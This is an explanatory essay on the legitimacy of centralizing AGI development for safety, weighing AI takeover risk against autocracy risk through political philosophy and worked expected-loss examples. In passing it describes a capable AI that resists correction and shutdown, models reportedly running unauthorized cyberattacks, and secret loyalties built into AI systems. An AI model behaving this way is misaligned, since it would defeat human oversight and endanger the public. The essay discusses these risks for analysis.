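# Who May Decide to Centralize AI Control for Safety? Consent, Authority and the Risk of Autocracy

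## What is the objection, and what is it an objection to?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Several companies are trying to build it, and some hope to then build superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Some people who think this could end in catastrophe want to move the work from the competing companies to a single project or authority. They usually concede that whoever had sole control of the technology might use it to rule as a dictator, but they think the risk is worth taking. The legitimacy objection is that nobody has the standing to take that risk on everyone's behalf, even if the expected benefits outweigh it. Having standing means being the right party to make a decision, whether or not one decides correctly.

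No such project exists as of early December 2026. Private companies are still competing under a voluntary accord with the White House, and Congress has not settled on a bill, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### The two risks

Misalignment risk is the chance that AI systems pursue goals people did not intend and that people lose control of them. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, rather than writing its goals into it directly, and then judge from its conduct what it has learned. A system could behave well throughout training and still have learned an unintended goal. If it is also very capable, it has a reason to resist correction, since people could keep it from its goal by switching it off. The worst case, in which people permanently lose the ability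 to stop it, is usually called AI takeover.

Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI takeover from past cases. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", which could also include misuse and dictatorship. These are personal judgements, but there is some evidence behind them. Associated Press reports that current models have carried out cyberattacks without authorization, which is far short of takeover but is the kind of conduct people worry about.

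Autocracy risk is the chance that a person or small group uses control of AI to rule without effective limits, perhaps permanently. Dictators have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to run the administration, and any of those people can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a ruler who controlled the systems would need far fewer people to cooperate.

### What central control means, and the case for it

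Under central control, only one project or authority may develop the most capable AI, and it can keep everyone else from doing so. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the American version in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. A government could centralize control by merging all the existing AGI projects or by shutting down all but the leader. In the discussion under the forum version of the paper, one of the two gave a more precise test, which is whether there is "just one project doing pre-training". Pre-training is the large and very expensive first run, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data before its developers refine it.

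By that test, safety rules for many developers do not count as centralization, and neither does a regulator who must approve each new training run. The clarification answered a commenter who thought that sufficiently strict regulation amounts to centralization, because a central body then decides who may train what. The commenter has a point, but under regulation several organizations still hold the technology, and the fear of concentrated power is about one organization holding it. Public ownership is also different from centralization. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), arguing that AI "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs", but a state could in principle own several competing laboratories without centralizing control.

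Advocates of central control argue that developers racing to reach AGI first have a reason to hurry, and can save time by cutting back on safety work. Without rivals, much of that reason would disappear. A single project would also give thieves fewer targets. A government could put its best protection around one set of model weights, the numbers that training produces and that together make up the model, and a rival state would find it harder to catch up by stealing them. That would lengthen the project's lead, and with a long lead it could pause for a while at the crucial time, which Hadshar and Davidson place between human-level AI and superintelligence. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a newer version of the case in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He thinks that even the ability to pause for a few months could be hugely valuable,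 and adds that a monopolist could introduce the less dangerous uses of AI first and ban some uses outright.

The same commenter offered an argument that does not depend on racing. Each attempt to build AGI is like a draw from an urn that contains some bad balls, and if a single bad ball is enough for catastrophe, fewer draws are safer. If each project had a 3% chance of disaster (an invented figure) and the projects failed independently, four projects would carry a risk of 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11.5%. The independence is doubtful, because companies that use similar methods will tend to make the same mistakes, and then each extra project adds less risk. One author disputed the urn comparison. A single responsible laboratory might find a way to align AI and share it, or publish evidence so alarming that everyone else takes more care, so one good draw could rescue the rest. The same author expected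 this to hold by a large margin for the next few years but thought it "could easily reverse" once AI is superhuman. That is a sizeable concession, since advocates of central control fear the superhuman period most.

The features that make a single project safer also make it more useful to a would-be dictator. No rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing inside it. It would have no commercial reason to sell its best systems, so the gap between its capabilities and everyone else's would widen. It would also be very close to the US government. Hadshar and Davidson also worry about secret loyalties, undetected biases that lead an AI system to serve its developers or some small clique. Designers could build checks and balances into the project, but those would depend on policy, which people in power can reverse more easily than they can get rid of a competitor.

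They find it "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it is probably net bad because it concentrates power. That guess depends largely on two predictions: that China would respond to an American merger by speeding up and trying harder to steal the weights, and that regulation could curb most of the racing between American companies. They also put the risk of doom from misalignment below 10%, lower than many people do, and say they have not modelled the trade-off between takeover and concentrated power. They call the work a rough research note and list weak regulation among the ways they could turn out wrong. Two years later, Congress still has no agreed bill, and that possibility looks more serious. MacAskill, writing for the same institute, tentatively favours a monopoly governed by a coalition of countries. An informed person can therefore favour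 the trade, and the legitimacy objection has to work against someone who does.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that central control would cut the chance of AI takeover from 10% to 6% and raise the chance of lasting autocracy from 2% to 5%. We can compare the options by their expected loss, which is the sum of each outcome's badness multiplied by its probability. Takeover counts as a loss of 1, lasting autocracy as 0.5, and everything else as 0.

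| | Competing developers | Central control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of AI takeover | 10% | 6% |
| Chance of lasting autocracy | 2% | 5% |
| Expected loss | 0.10 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.11 | 0.06 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.085 |

Central control comes out ahead, and it would do so under quite different views of how bad autocracy is. It lowers the risk of takeover by four percentage points and raises the risk of autocracy by three, so it stays ahead until autocracy counts as more than a third worse than takeover. Someone who thinks the two equally bad would still choose it, with an expected loss of 0.11 against 0.12. The size of the safety gain matters much more. If centralizing cut the chance of takeover only from 10% to 9%, the expected loss under central control would be 0.115, and the competing developers would come out slightly ahead. That is more or less what Hadshar and Davidson expect.

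But leave the original figures alone, and hand them to someone who could actually bring central control about, say a president with a compliant legislature. Suppose the figures are right and the president knows it. The objection is that this is still not enough. In premises:

1. Central control would change the risks that everyone faces, lowering the chance of AI takeover and raising the chance of lasting autocracy.
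2. The change may well reduce the expected loss.
3. Whoever imposes central control makes a binding decision for others: they may not build the technology themselves, and they must live with the new mixture of risks.
4. Making a binding decision of this gravity for others requires legitimacy, a moral right to make it, and that right comes from authorization, an act by which the people affected, or their proper representatives, give someone the right to decide.
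5. Getting the calculation right does not authorize anyone.
6. No expert, company or government has so far received authorization to accept this risk for everyone.
7. So nobody may now impose central control on the strength of the calculation.

Premise 2 takes the risk calculation as given, which makes the argument unusual in a debate that is mostly about probabilities. The argument depends mainly on premises 4 to 6, and a defender of central control can attack any of them. Premise 4 may be too strict for an emergency. Premise 5 is doubtful if being reliably right about a danger gives a person some right to act on it. An elected government might dispute premise 6, at least for its own citizens, by claiming that they have already authorized it to make such decisions.

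The conclusion is also limited to how the decision is made. It leaves open whether central control would be good if the right people agreed to it, so someone could accept everything above and still think central control is the best hope for humanity. It also does not justify the present arrangement, in which a few companies expose everyone to risk, also without their consent.

Under this objection, legitimacy is a condition that a decision to centralize must meet before anyone acts on the expected advantages. The objection is easy to confuse with two practical complaints. One is that the numbers are wrong, for instance that 10% is far too high for takeover or 5% too low for autocracy, and better evidence could settle that. The other is that central control would not work, because China would race harder or a bureaucracy would botch the job, and a cleverer design might help with that. Neither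 the evidence nor the design would give the president in the example the right to decide. Nearly everything Hadshar and Davidson say against centralizing belongs with these practical complaints. They do remark that it is unfair for the many to lose influence, but they count the unfairness as one more disadvantage. MacAskill similarly lists "more legitimate" among the advantages of an international project over a purely American one, alongside a larger lead and a better chance of sharing the benefits. Listing legitimacy this way implies that a project with less of it could make up for the lack with other advantages.

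### Legitimacy, justification and mere acceptance

Premise 5 relies on a distinction that A. John Simmons draws in *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999) between justifying the state and establishing a particular state's legitimacy. Justifying the state means answering the anarchist by showing that some achievable kind of state is morally acceptable and better than the feasible alternatives without one. Legitimacy is a particular state's exclusive moral right to impose binding duties on its subjects, to have them comply, and to use coercion if they do not. On the view Simmons takes from John Locke, that right depends on the actual history between the state and its subjects, above all on whether they freely consented.

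So a state can be of a justified kind and still have no right to rule. Simmons illustrates this with the minimal state that Robert Nozick defended, which protects people and does little else. Suppose outsiders imposed such a state on a people entirely by force. It might provide everything that makes minimal states a good idea, but it would have no more right to enforce justice than any group of its subjects.

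An AGI project is not a state, but central control is like one in the ways that matter here, because someone must forbid everyone else from training such models and enforce the ban. The worked example is therefore a justification in Simmons's sense, though a partial one, because it compares only two options on two risks. If it succeeds, it gives people a good reason to authorize the project, but Simmons is explicit that a reason to consent does not let anyone assume the consent. He also reads Locke as holding that people cannot bind themselves by consent to an arrangement that is immoral or leaves them worse off than they would be without it. The calculation therefore still matters to someone who accepts the objection, because a vote for a reckless project would not make it legitimate.

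Social scientists often use "legitimate" differently. Following Max Weber, they call a regime legitimate when its subjects believe that it is, or feel loyal to it. This is better called perceived legitimacy. Simmons objects that such a definition would let a state create its own right to rule by indoctrinating people. The objection is especially strong here, because a project with sole control of the most capable AI, perhaps with secret loyalties built into it, would have better means of winning people over than any earlier government. Their approval afterwards would prove very little. A favourable poll beforehand is better evidence of what people want, but answering a poll doesn't amount to authorizing anyone.

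Simmons admits that his is the minority view. Most contemporary philosophers, he says, think that the same arguments show a state to be both justified and legitimate. They follow Kant more than Locke, and if they are right, a good enough case for central control might itself confer authority, or at least come much closer to doing so than premise 5 allows. The Lockean view also faces a difficulty, because most people never chose the state they live in, as Simmons points out. A rule requiring each person's actual consent would therefore count against ordinary taxation and traffic law along with central control. An objector who wants to stop the president in the example without condemning every government needs a standard of authorization that requires less than unanimous consent but more than a correct calculation.

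## Why would a good expected-value calculation not settle who may decide?

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the political philosopher David Estlund proposes a standard between unanimous consent and a correct calculation. He thinks some political decisions are better than others and some people are better at telling which. He denies that this gives them authority, meaning the moral power to put others under a duty by commanding them. He replies to such experts, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

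Estlund's main comparison is with medicine. It would be stupid to hold a vote on a life-and-death treatment, and patients sensibly defer to doctors, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people never consented to their government, and Estlund uses religion to show that expertise can't take the place of that consent. Suppose one religion is true and its leaders know what ought to be done. If knowledge conferred authority, everyone else would have to obey them, and few people accept that, however sure they are of their own faith.

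He concludes that a government's claim to authority must be acceptable to every qualified point of view, but not to everyone. Someone who thinks his race should rule the others does not hold a qualified view, so his objections have no moral weight. A qualified view can still be mistaken, so a Catholic government may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine even if the doctrine is true.

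He also thinks that the quality of decisions matters. If only fairness mattered, a coin toss would do as well as an election, since nobody has more influence over it than anyone else. On his view, a procedure has authority if it does better than chance and is the most accurate of the procedures acceptable to all qualified views. He compares it to a jury trial. A jailer must not release a prisoner because he thinks the jury got it wrong, partly because a trial is a fairly accurate way of finding out who is guilty.

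The president in the worked example knows that central control would reduce the total expected loss, but other people have only the word of the president or the advisers. Someone could doubt that word without being crazy or vicious, so the doubters' view qualifies, and the president may not impose the project by appealing to figures they do not accept. If a proper democratic procedure adopted the same project on the same figures, the decision would bind the doubters, within limits, even if the figures later turned out to be wrong.

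A defender of central control could draw on Estlund's account of how a government can have authority over people who never consented. He argues that refusing authority has no effect if the refusal is morally wrong. If a man owes his neighbour a good deal of help, and she asks him to clean her garage under her direction, he does not escape the duty by wrongly saying no. A defender can say the same of refusing a project that might save billions of lives. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*, a critique of Estlund, argues that if wrongful refusals had no effect, people would be bound by expert procedures rather than democratic ones, because expert procedures solve urgent problems better. Estlund's reply has to be that qualified people will not agree on who the experts are. But he also says that the neighbour may not force the man to clean the garage, and central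 control needs force because someone has to stop the other developers.

The expert/boss fallacy is to treat expertise as a sufficient reason to hold power. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses how the philosopher Jason Brennan avoids it, by arguing instead that incompetence is a reason not to hold power. That is a decent argument for taking AI away from reckless companies. But central control also gives AI to someone, and Brennan's argument does not establish who that should be.

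### Dahl's case against guardians

Estlund grants that the experts exist. The political scientist Robert Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, doubted that anyone could be an expert on decisions of this kind. He was arguing against guardianship, the idea found in Plato that a small group with superior knowledge and virtue should rule. He chose nuclear weapons as the hardest case for defenders of democracy, because few policies are as complex and none could harm more people.

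Guardians would need moral understanding as well as technical knowledge. Whether a country may risk a nuclear war in order to deter one is a moral question, and Dahl saw no reason to think that the few people who made nuclear policy were better at moral questions than anyone else. Specializing might even have made them worse. Their technical record was not reassuring either. The United States began putting several independently targeted warheads on a single missile, although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. The Soviet Union did, and by the time of the lecture the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to single warheads. In 1982 the warning centre of the North American air defence command still had no reliable emergency power supply.

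Dahl then asks us to choose between two strategies. One offers a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came, it would kill virtually everyone in the United States. The other offers a much smaller chance of avoiding war, but a war would kill perhaps a quarter of the population. Experts might help estimate the probabilities, but Dahl says there cannot be an expert answer to which gamble to take. A choice between more risk of AI takeover and more risk of autocracy looks like the same kind of gamble.

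How much the moral judgement matters depends on the size of the safety gain. In the worked example, central control cuts the chance of takeover by four percentage points and wins on most views of how bad autocracy is, so a defender could argue that the judgement hardly matters. If it cut the chance by only two points, it would win only for people who think lasting autocracy is less than two-thirds as bad as takeover, and expertise in AI doesn't show whether they are right.

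In much of his lecture, Dahl argues that guardians would govern badly. He says power would corrupt them and subordinates would tell them what they wanted to hear. These are good reasons to distrust a favourable calculation, but they do not apply to a project that we have assumed would reduce total risk. His point about moral judgement still applies to such a project, as does his point about whether people could ever get their power back.

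### Judging authority by its results

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz based his theory of authority, the service conception, on what authority does for the people under it. On this view, which he restated in *El problema de la autoridad* (2006), an authority is legitimate over someone if two conditions hold. First, the person would better act on the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority than by not following it. Second, acting on the right reasons in the matter is more important than deciding for oneself.

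Raz's example is the law on medicines. Someone who follows it avoids dangers she could not assess herself, and she can rely on other people following it too. If the law served the drug companies instead of their customers, it might have no authority over her. Marriage fails the second condition, at least in cultures where people can enter it only by their own choice. Both conditions hold at the scene of an accident, because saving lives requires someone to be in charge. Raz thinks politics contains many similar but less dramatic cases.

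Suppose a government orders an AI company to stop training its next model. The company has a strong reason not to cause a catastrophe, but left to its own judgement it will probably carry on, since stopping alone would only give the lead to a competitor. It would serve its own reasons better by obeying a ban that stops everyone. And building something that could kill people is hardly a personal matter like marriage. So if centralizing control really would reduce total risk, Raz's conditions for legitimate authority seem to hold, and the company has a duty to obey although it never consented and nobody voted. On Raz's view, a vote would add authority only by making the orders sounder or easier to follow. In *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (2012), David Rondel argues that this is a defect, because Raz cannot explain why democratic decisions might give people a reason to comply that doesn't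 depend on the decisions being useful.

Even without Rondel's criticism, Raz's account helps the defender less than it first appears. His conditions are about people who have to obey. Most people were never going to train an AI model, so for them the ban changes only the risks they live with. A company may well do better by obeying, but that does not explain why anyone may raise a farmer's chance of living under a dictator. It may also be that people ought to decide for themselves whether to accept that chance, in which case the second condition fails. Raz himself thought political authorities probably have less authority than they claim. The right to stop training runs would not include a right to rule in other matters, so a project that turned into a dictatorship would exceed whatever authority it had.

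Richard Arneson (2003) goes further than Raz in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*. He holds that when democracy is legitimate, it is because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. According to a summary called *An argument against a basic right to democratic say*, he reasons that only results can justify a right that gives someone significant power over the lives of others. Arneson is as suspicious as Estlund of people who want power over others, but he includes voters among them because a vote is a share in that power. He therefore concludes that nobody has a basic right to a vote.

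If Arneson is right, a correct calculation can confer legitimacy, and the objection is wrong to claim that it authorizes no one. But he judges a form of government by how it works over time, and the president is proposing a single act. So we would have to compare a country whose presidents may override the usual procedure whenever they believe a calculation supports it with a country whose presidents may not. The first country gets this decision right, but it also lets later presidents act on calculations that may be wrong. Someone who cares only about results could reasonably prefer the second country and tell the president to go to Congress, though that is harder to defend if there is no time to do so.

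Our intuitions about the president may also be unreliable. In another of Simmons's cases, a state annexes its neighbour's territory by force and then governs it well, and we are meant to feel that it still has no right to rule there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) records the reply that real annexing states invariably treat the population unjustly, and that this may be influencing our reaction. Likewise, people told to assume that an AGI project reduces total risk may not fully assume it, though a real president can't assume it either.

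### Disagreement among the experts

Nobody knows the figures that the president in the example knows. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or some similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5%, but the average was about 16%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put it at 10% or more. When the question was specifically about such an outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%, although this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Different respondents answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the mismatch suggests that the estimates are rough.

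Dahl had noticed the same thing in an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Respondents chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 of them, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the first, but when the experimenters described the same options in different words, most chose the second. Sophisticated respondents changed their minds as often as naive ones.

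More recently, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). They fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the arguments, and a defender could propose counting only the experts who know them. But somebody would have to choose those experts, and people who worry most about AI are probably more likely to have studied the reasons for worrying. Neither survey asked how much central control would raise the chance of autocracy, an estimate the calculation needs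 just as much.

An expected value can be calculated even when people disagree about how much central control would reduce the risk of takeover. If there is an even chance that it cuts the risk by four points and an even chance that it cuts it by one, the expected cut is 2.5 points, which is enough given the other figures in the example. But disagreement affects who may act on the answer. It makes Estlund's doubters hard to dismiss, since many researchers share their doubts. It also creates a problem for Raz. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority exists to make up for the subject's own unreliability, so it is justified only if people who adopt a policy of obeying the expert don't run into much the same problem again. Someone who cannot judge the chance of AI takeover will also struggle to judge whose estimate to trust. With medicines, by contrast, people can rely on trials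 and a long record. Nikolas Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, asks whether Raz also tacitly requires the subject to reliably believe that the authority meets his test. If he does, a project whose benefits only insiders could recognize would have no authority over anyone else.

### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement also matters when several parties can each act alone. Even if they all mean well, their estimates of whether an action is a good idea will differ, and the action happens as soon as one of them thinks it is. The decision therefore falls to the most optimistic party, who is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

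Suppose central control would cut the chance of takeover by one percentage point, but would be worth imposing only if it cut that chance by more than 1.5 points. Five governments could each impose it, and they estimate the cut at 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.9 points. The average estimate is exactly right and four of the governments would not act, but the fifth would impose central control. If each government independently has a 20% chance of overestimating the cut by enough to act, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If they had to decide by majority, at least three would have to make that mistake, and the chance of that is about 6%.

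Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position be more reluctant to act on their own estimates. They could pool their information, defer to the group, or at least remember that their own estimate is decisive only when everyone else's is lower. A president with a favourable estimate should wonder why others who could have acted did not.

How much this counts against central control depends on how many parties could impose it. If only the American and Chinese governments could, the same 20% chance of error for each gives a 36% chance overall, and less if both relied on the same few experts. The curse also applies to AI companies, since the least worried one will build first. It reverses if every party has a veto. If central control were a good idea, and each of five governments had a 20% chance of wrongly refusing, a unanimity rule would block it 67% of the time. The argument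 is entirely about accuracy, so Arneson could accept all of it. Five governments that pooled their estimates and got the answer right would still need a further reason why they may decide for everyone else.

### Whose values go into the calculation

Every expected-value estimate depends on a judgment of how bad each outcome would be. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp complained that a small and unrepresentative group had made these judgments in the study of existential risk. Existential risks are usually defined as threats of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and someone has to decide what that potential is. According to Cremer and Kemp, the field's most influential approach took its answer from transhumanism, from total utilitarianism, which aims at the largest possible sum of wellbeing, and from longtermism, which gives great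 weight to the far future. They feared that this approach could encourage dangerous measures, because nearly any measure looks worthwhile if it slightly improves the odds of an enormous future. They wanted researchers to study how catastrophes might happen separately from the ethics of what would be lost, and they wanted policy recommendations to be made more democratically.

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Cremer introduced the paper, objected that it took on too much at once and asserted some of its charges without arguing for them. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) gives a better answer, though it was not written as a reply. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which looks at the benefits to people alive now, justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They also agree that democratic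 governments cannot base their policy on longtermism, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation. So people don't need unusual values to think that preventing AI takeover is worth a great deal of effort. But the calculation must also include any increase in the chance of permanent dictatorship, and governments have no standard way to value that, as they do for a lower chance of death.

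AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an opinion piece, makes a similar complaint about the staff of AI companies. It cites a guess by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. Someone with that view would count some AI takeovers as no great loss. But this is one person's guess, and the piece relies heavily on who has lived with or married whom, while conceding that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. It then recommends its own moral theory and suggests that the US government keep utilitarians from influencing AI, which would replace one small group's values with another's.

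### A mistake that nobody could correct

Dahl's remaining argument applies even to guardians who are good at the job. People who delegate power can take it back, but under guardianship they would have given it up for good, and their only recourse would be revolution. He admits that a democratic people makes mistakes, but says that it also learns by making them. Secrecy can prevent this learning even in a democracy. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* cites French nuclear tests in Polynesia, where secrecy helped the authorities to expose thousands of civilians to radiation. Dahl could assume that revolution was possible, but a ruler whose AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials might have little to fear from one.

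One reply is that people could not correct an AI takeover either. In the worked example, the chance of a permanent outcome, either AI takeover or autocracy, is 12% with competing developers and 11% under central control. Someone who cared only about keeping the ability to correct mistakes would therefore choose central control, by a small margin. Arneson could also include the loss of that ability in the calculation, as a reason to count autocracy as very bad.

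But the president still has to justify the decision to people who disagree with it. A government that overrides a minority can normally tell them to campaign against the policy and try to reverse it at the next election. The president cannot honestly promise them that chance, because part of the risk is that no future election could change anything. The doubters would have to accept a judgement they reasonably dispute and risk losing any means of challenging it.

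## Is it wrong to expose people to a catastrophic risk they have not agreed to?

The president's decision exposes the doubters to a new risk they never agreed to. Philosophers call this a risk imposition, which means exposing others to a chance of harm by one's own choice. Everybody imposes risks on others every day without asking, so the lack of consent can't be all that is wrong with the decision, though many people would say it is enough to make it wrong.

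### The paralysis problem

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes what would happen if every risk needed actual consent. Anyone could veto your driving in their town, and you could veto their coal fire because the smoke is bad for you. The result would be what he calls "a society of stalemates". Even nearly harmless acts would need consent. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* gives the example of making toast, which has a chance on the order of one in billions of starting a fire that kills somebody else. Philosophers call this general blocking of action the paralysis problem, and a theory that avoids it has to say which risks need consent.

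*Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (Zimmerman, 2006) summarizes a case from Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks" in which a woman turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. Thomson claims that the woman ought not to have caused the death, but that it was permissible for her to turn on the stove. So a right not to be killed doesn't automatically include a right that nobody ever do anything that might kill you.

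Strict rules against harm cause a similar problem over long periods. In *The paralysis argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) point out that many everyday actions have major consequences that nobody can foresee. They argue that applying the usual constraints on doing harm to those consequences would require us to do as little as possible, which is absurd. Anyone who relied on such constraints to object to central control would also have to condemn ordinary safety regulation.

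An alternative is to allow any risk whose total benefits outweigh it. Hansson tests this with a gas leak in a factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after he finishes, or they can release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if they send him and 10 if they don't. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him. This complaint is weaker against the president than against the managers, because under central control nearly everyone would face both the higher chance of autocracy and the lower chance of takeover.

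He also doubts that expected values are a good guide to events that happen only once. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will die each year, because chance averages out over so many accidents. There is no such averaging for a nuclear war or the creation of AGI. A defender of central control can answer that a lower chance of disaster is worth having even for an event that happens only once. That seems right, but it is a much smaller benefit than reliably saving about 100 lives a year.

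### How large the risk is

Perhaps people have a right only against large risks. Then making toast is permissible despite the tiny risk of fire, but playing Russian roulette on an unwilling person is not, even if the gun doesn't go off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared AI companies to people playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth. One bullet in six chambers gives about a 17% chance of death, which is within the 10 to 20% chance that Hinton gives of AI wiping out humanity. The comparison fits the president less well, because other people created the risk and central control would make a terrible outcome slightly less likely overall.

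Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, doubted that a believer in natural rights could say where to draw the line between large and small risks. If stealing a penny violates someone's rights, then a harm doesn't have to reach a minimum size to violate rights, and it is hard to see why it should have to reach a minimum probability.

In practice people do draw such lines. Hansson reports that the most common proposals for an acceptable risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. In the worked example, central control raises the chance of lasting autocracy by three percentage points, which is 300 times the highest of those limits. The limits are for the risk of death, not of living under a dictator, but even a true increase of a tenth of a percentage point would be far larger than anything regulators would normally consider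 negligible.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, applies this kind of reasoning to AI companies. He imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks the passenger, who is travelling with his two closest relatives, whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing them all. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He thinks Altman has more reason for restraint than the driver, because nobody knows the probability of catastrophe in Altman's case, the stakes are vastly greater, and the driver at least asks. I think the comparison of stakes is less simple, since a very useful AI system is worth much more than five minutes, and larger benefits can justify larger risks.

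Häggström borrows the idea of a Faust parameter from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It is the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%, because many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. Häggström won't state his own, but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be more than 10%. He also warns against applying the limit to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2% chance of extinction, the total chance of extinction after 35 releases would be about 51% (1 − 0.98³⁵).

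Autocracy risk also accumulates. A project with a 1% chance each year of falling into the hands of a would-be dictator has about a 26% chance of doing so within 30 years. The 5% in the worked example is therefore quite optimistic unless it covers the project's whole life, and a president who estimated only the first few years would leave out most of the danger.

But a limit on the size of risks is not a reason to prefer the competing developers either, because the chance of takeover in the example is far above any ordinary limit under both arrangements. The size of the risk can explain why this decision needs more justification than making toast, but it doesn't settle which arrangement to choose.

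### Compensation and repair

Drivers are permitted to impose risks on pedestrians partly because their insurance will pay if they hit one. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often treat compensation as necessary to justify such activities. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) discusses a similar idea as an alternative to a risk threshold. On this view, people may infringe rights against risk if they compensate the victims.

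Nozick saw several problems with allowing people to violate others' rights as long as they pay compensation afterwards. Full compensation, as he defines it, leaves the victim as well off as if nothing had happened. But someone who asked beforehand would usually have had to pay more, because the victim could have bargained for a share of the benefit. Nozick calls this higher price market compensation, and thinks the best way to find it is to have the parties negotiate. People also fear some injuries even when they know they will be fully compensated. You might think your neighbour lucky to get $2,000 for a broken arm, but be nervous if a stranger told you that he might break yours next month and pay you the same. For some injuries, no compensation is enough, so a rule that allowed them only with compensation would in effect forbid them.

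Permanent autocracy is an injury that nobody can compensate. Money might make up for part of what people lost, but the dictator would owe it, and neither a court nor anyone else could make him pay, even if he had promised compensation before taking power.

A project could pay people in advance for the risk it imposes on them. Nozick considers a policy of compensating everyone who faces a risk, whether or not the harm follows, though he thinks it would be very cumbersome. An AGI project might give everyone a share of its profits from the start, which would be better than nothing. But if the project led to a dictatorship, the dictator could cancel the shares, and people would lose their compensation after suffering the harm it was meant to cover.

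Madeleine Hayenhjelm's *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* (2018) explores the view that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that is irreparable in principle, meaning the permanent loss of a whole kind of thing. This may explain why driving is permissible even though death is irreversible, since a road accident destroys a person and not a kind. A dictatorship that really lasted for ever would end self-government, which looks like the loss of a kind. In another version of the view, it is also wrong to risk a reparable harm that is greater than people could realistically repair. That would cover a dictatorship that lasted a century and then ended, as all past dictatorships have.

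AI takeover is at least as irreparable as autocracy, so if the principle forbids the president to centralize, it also forbids the companies to continue. The president may have no third option. An objector could say that a president who centralizes is responsible for imposing the risk of autocracy, while one who doesn't is responsible only for failing to stop the companies from imposing the risk of takeover. Most of us accept some distinction like this, since we don't let a surgeon kill one patient to save two others. But the distinction is less convincing for a president, who has a duty to protect people from what companies do.

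### Nozick's route to a monopoly

Nozick also used risk to defend a monopoly, in an argument that resembles the case for central control of AI. He imagined people without a government who hire private agencies to protect them. He argued that the strongest agency may forbid others to enforce justice by methods that risk punishing the innocent, provided it compensates them for the disadvantages of the ban. He thought a minimal state could arise this way without violating anyone's rights. We could compare the leading AI project to the strongest agency, and reckless rival developers to those who punish carelessly.

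Nozick probably wouldn't have thought that the AI companies were owed compensation. He thought we should compensate people who are barred from important activities that nearly everyone takes part in, such as an epileptic who is barred from driving for other people's safety. He saw no reason to compensate someone stopped from playing Russian roulette on others. Training the most capable AI models seems closer to Russian roulette than to driving.

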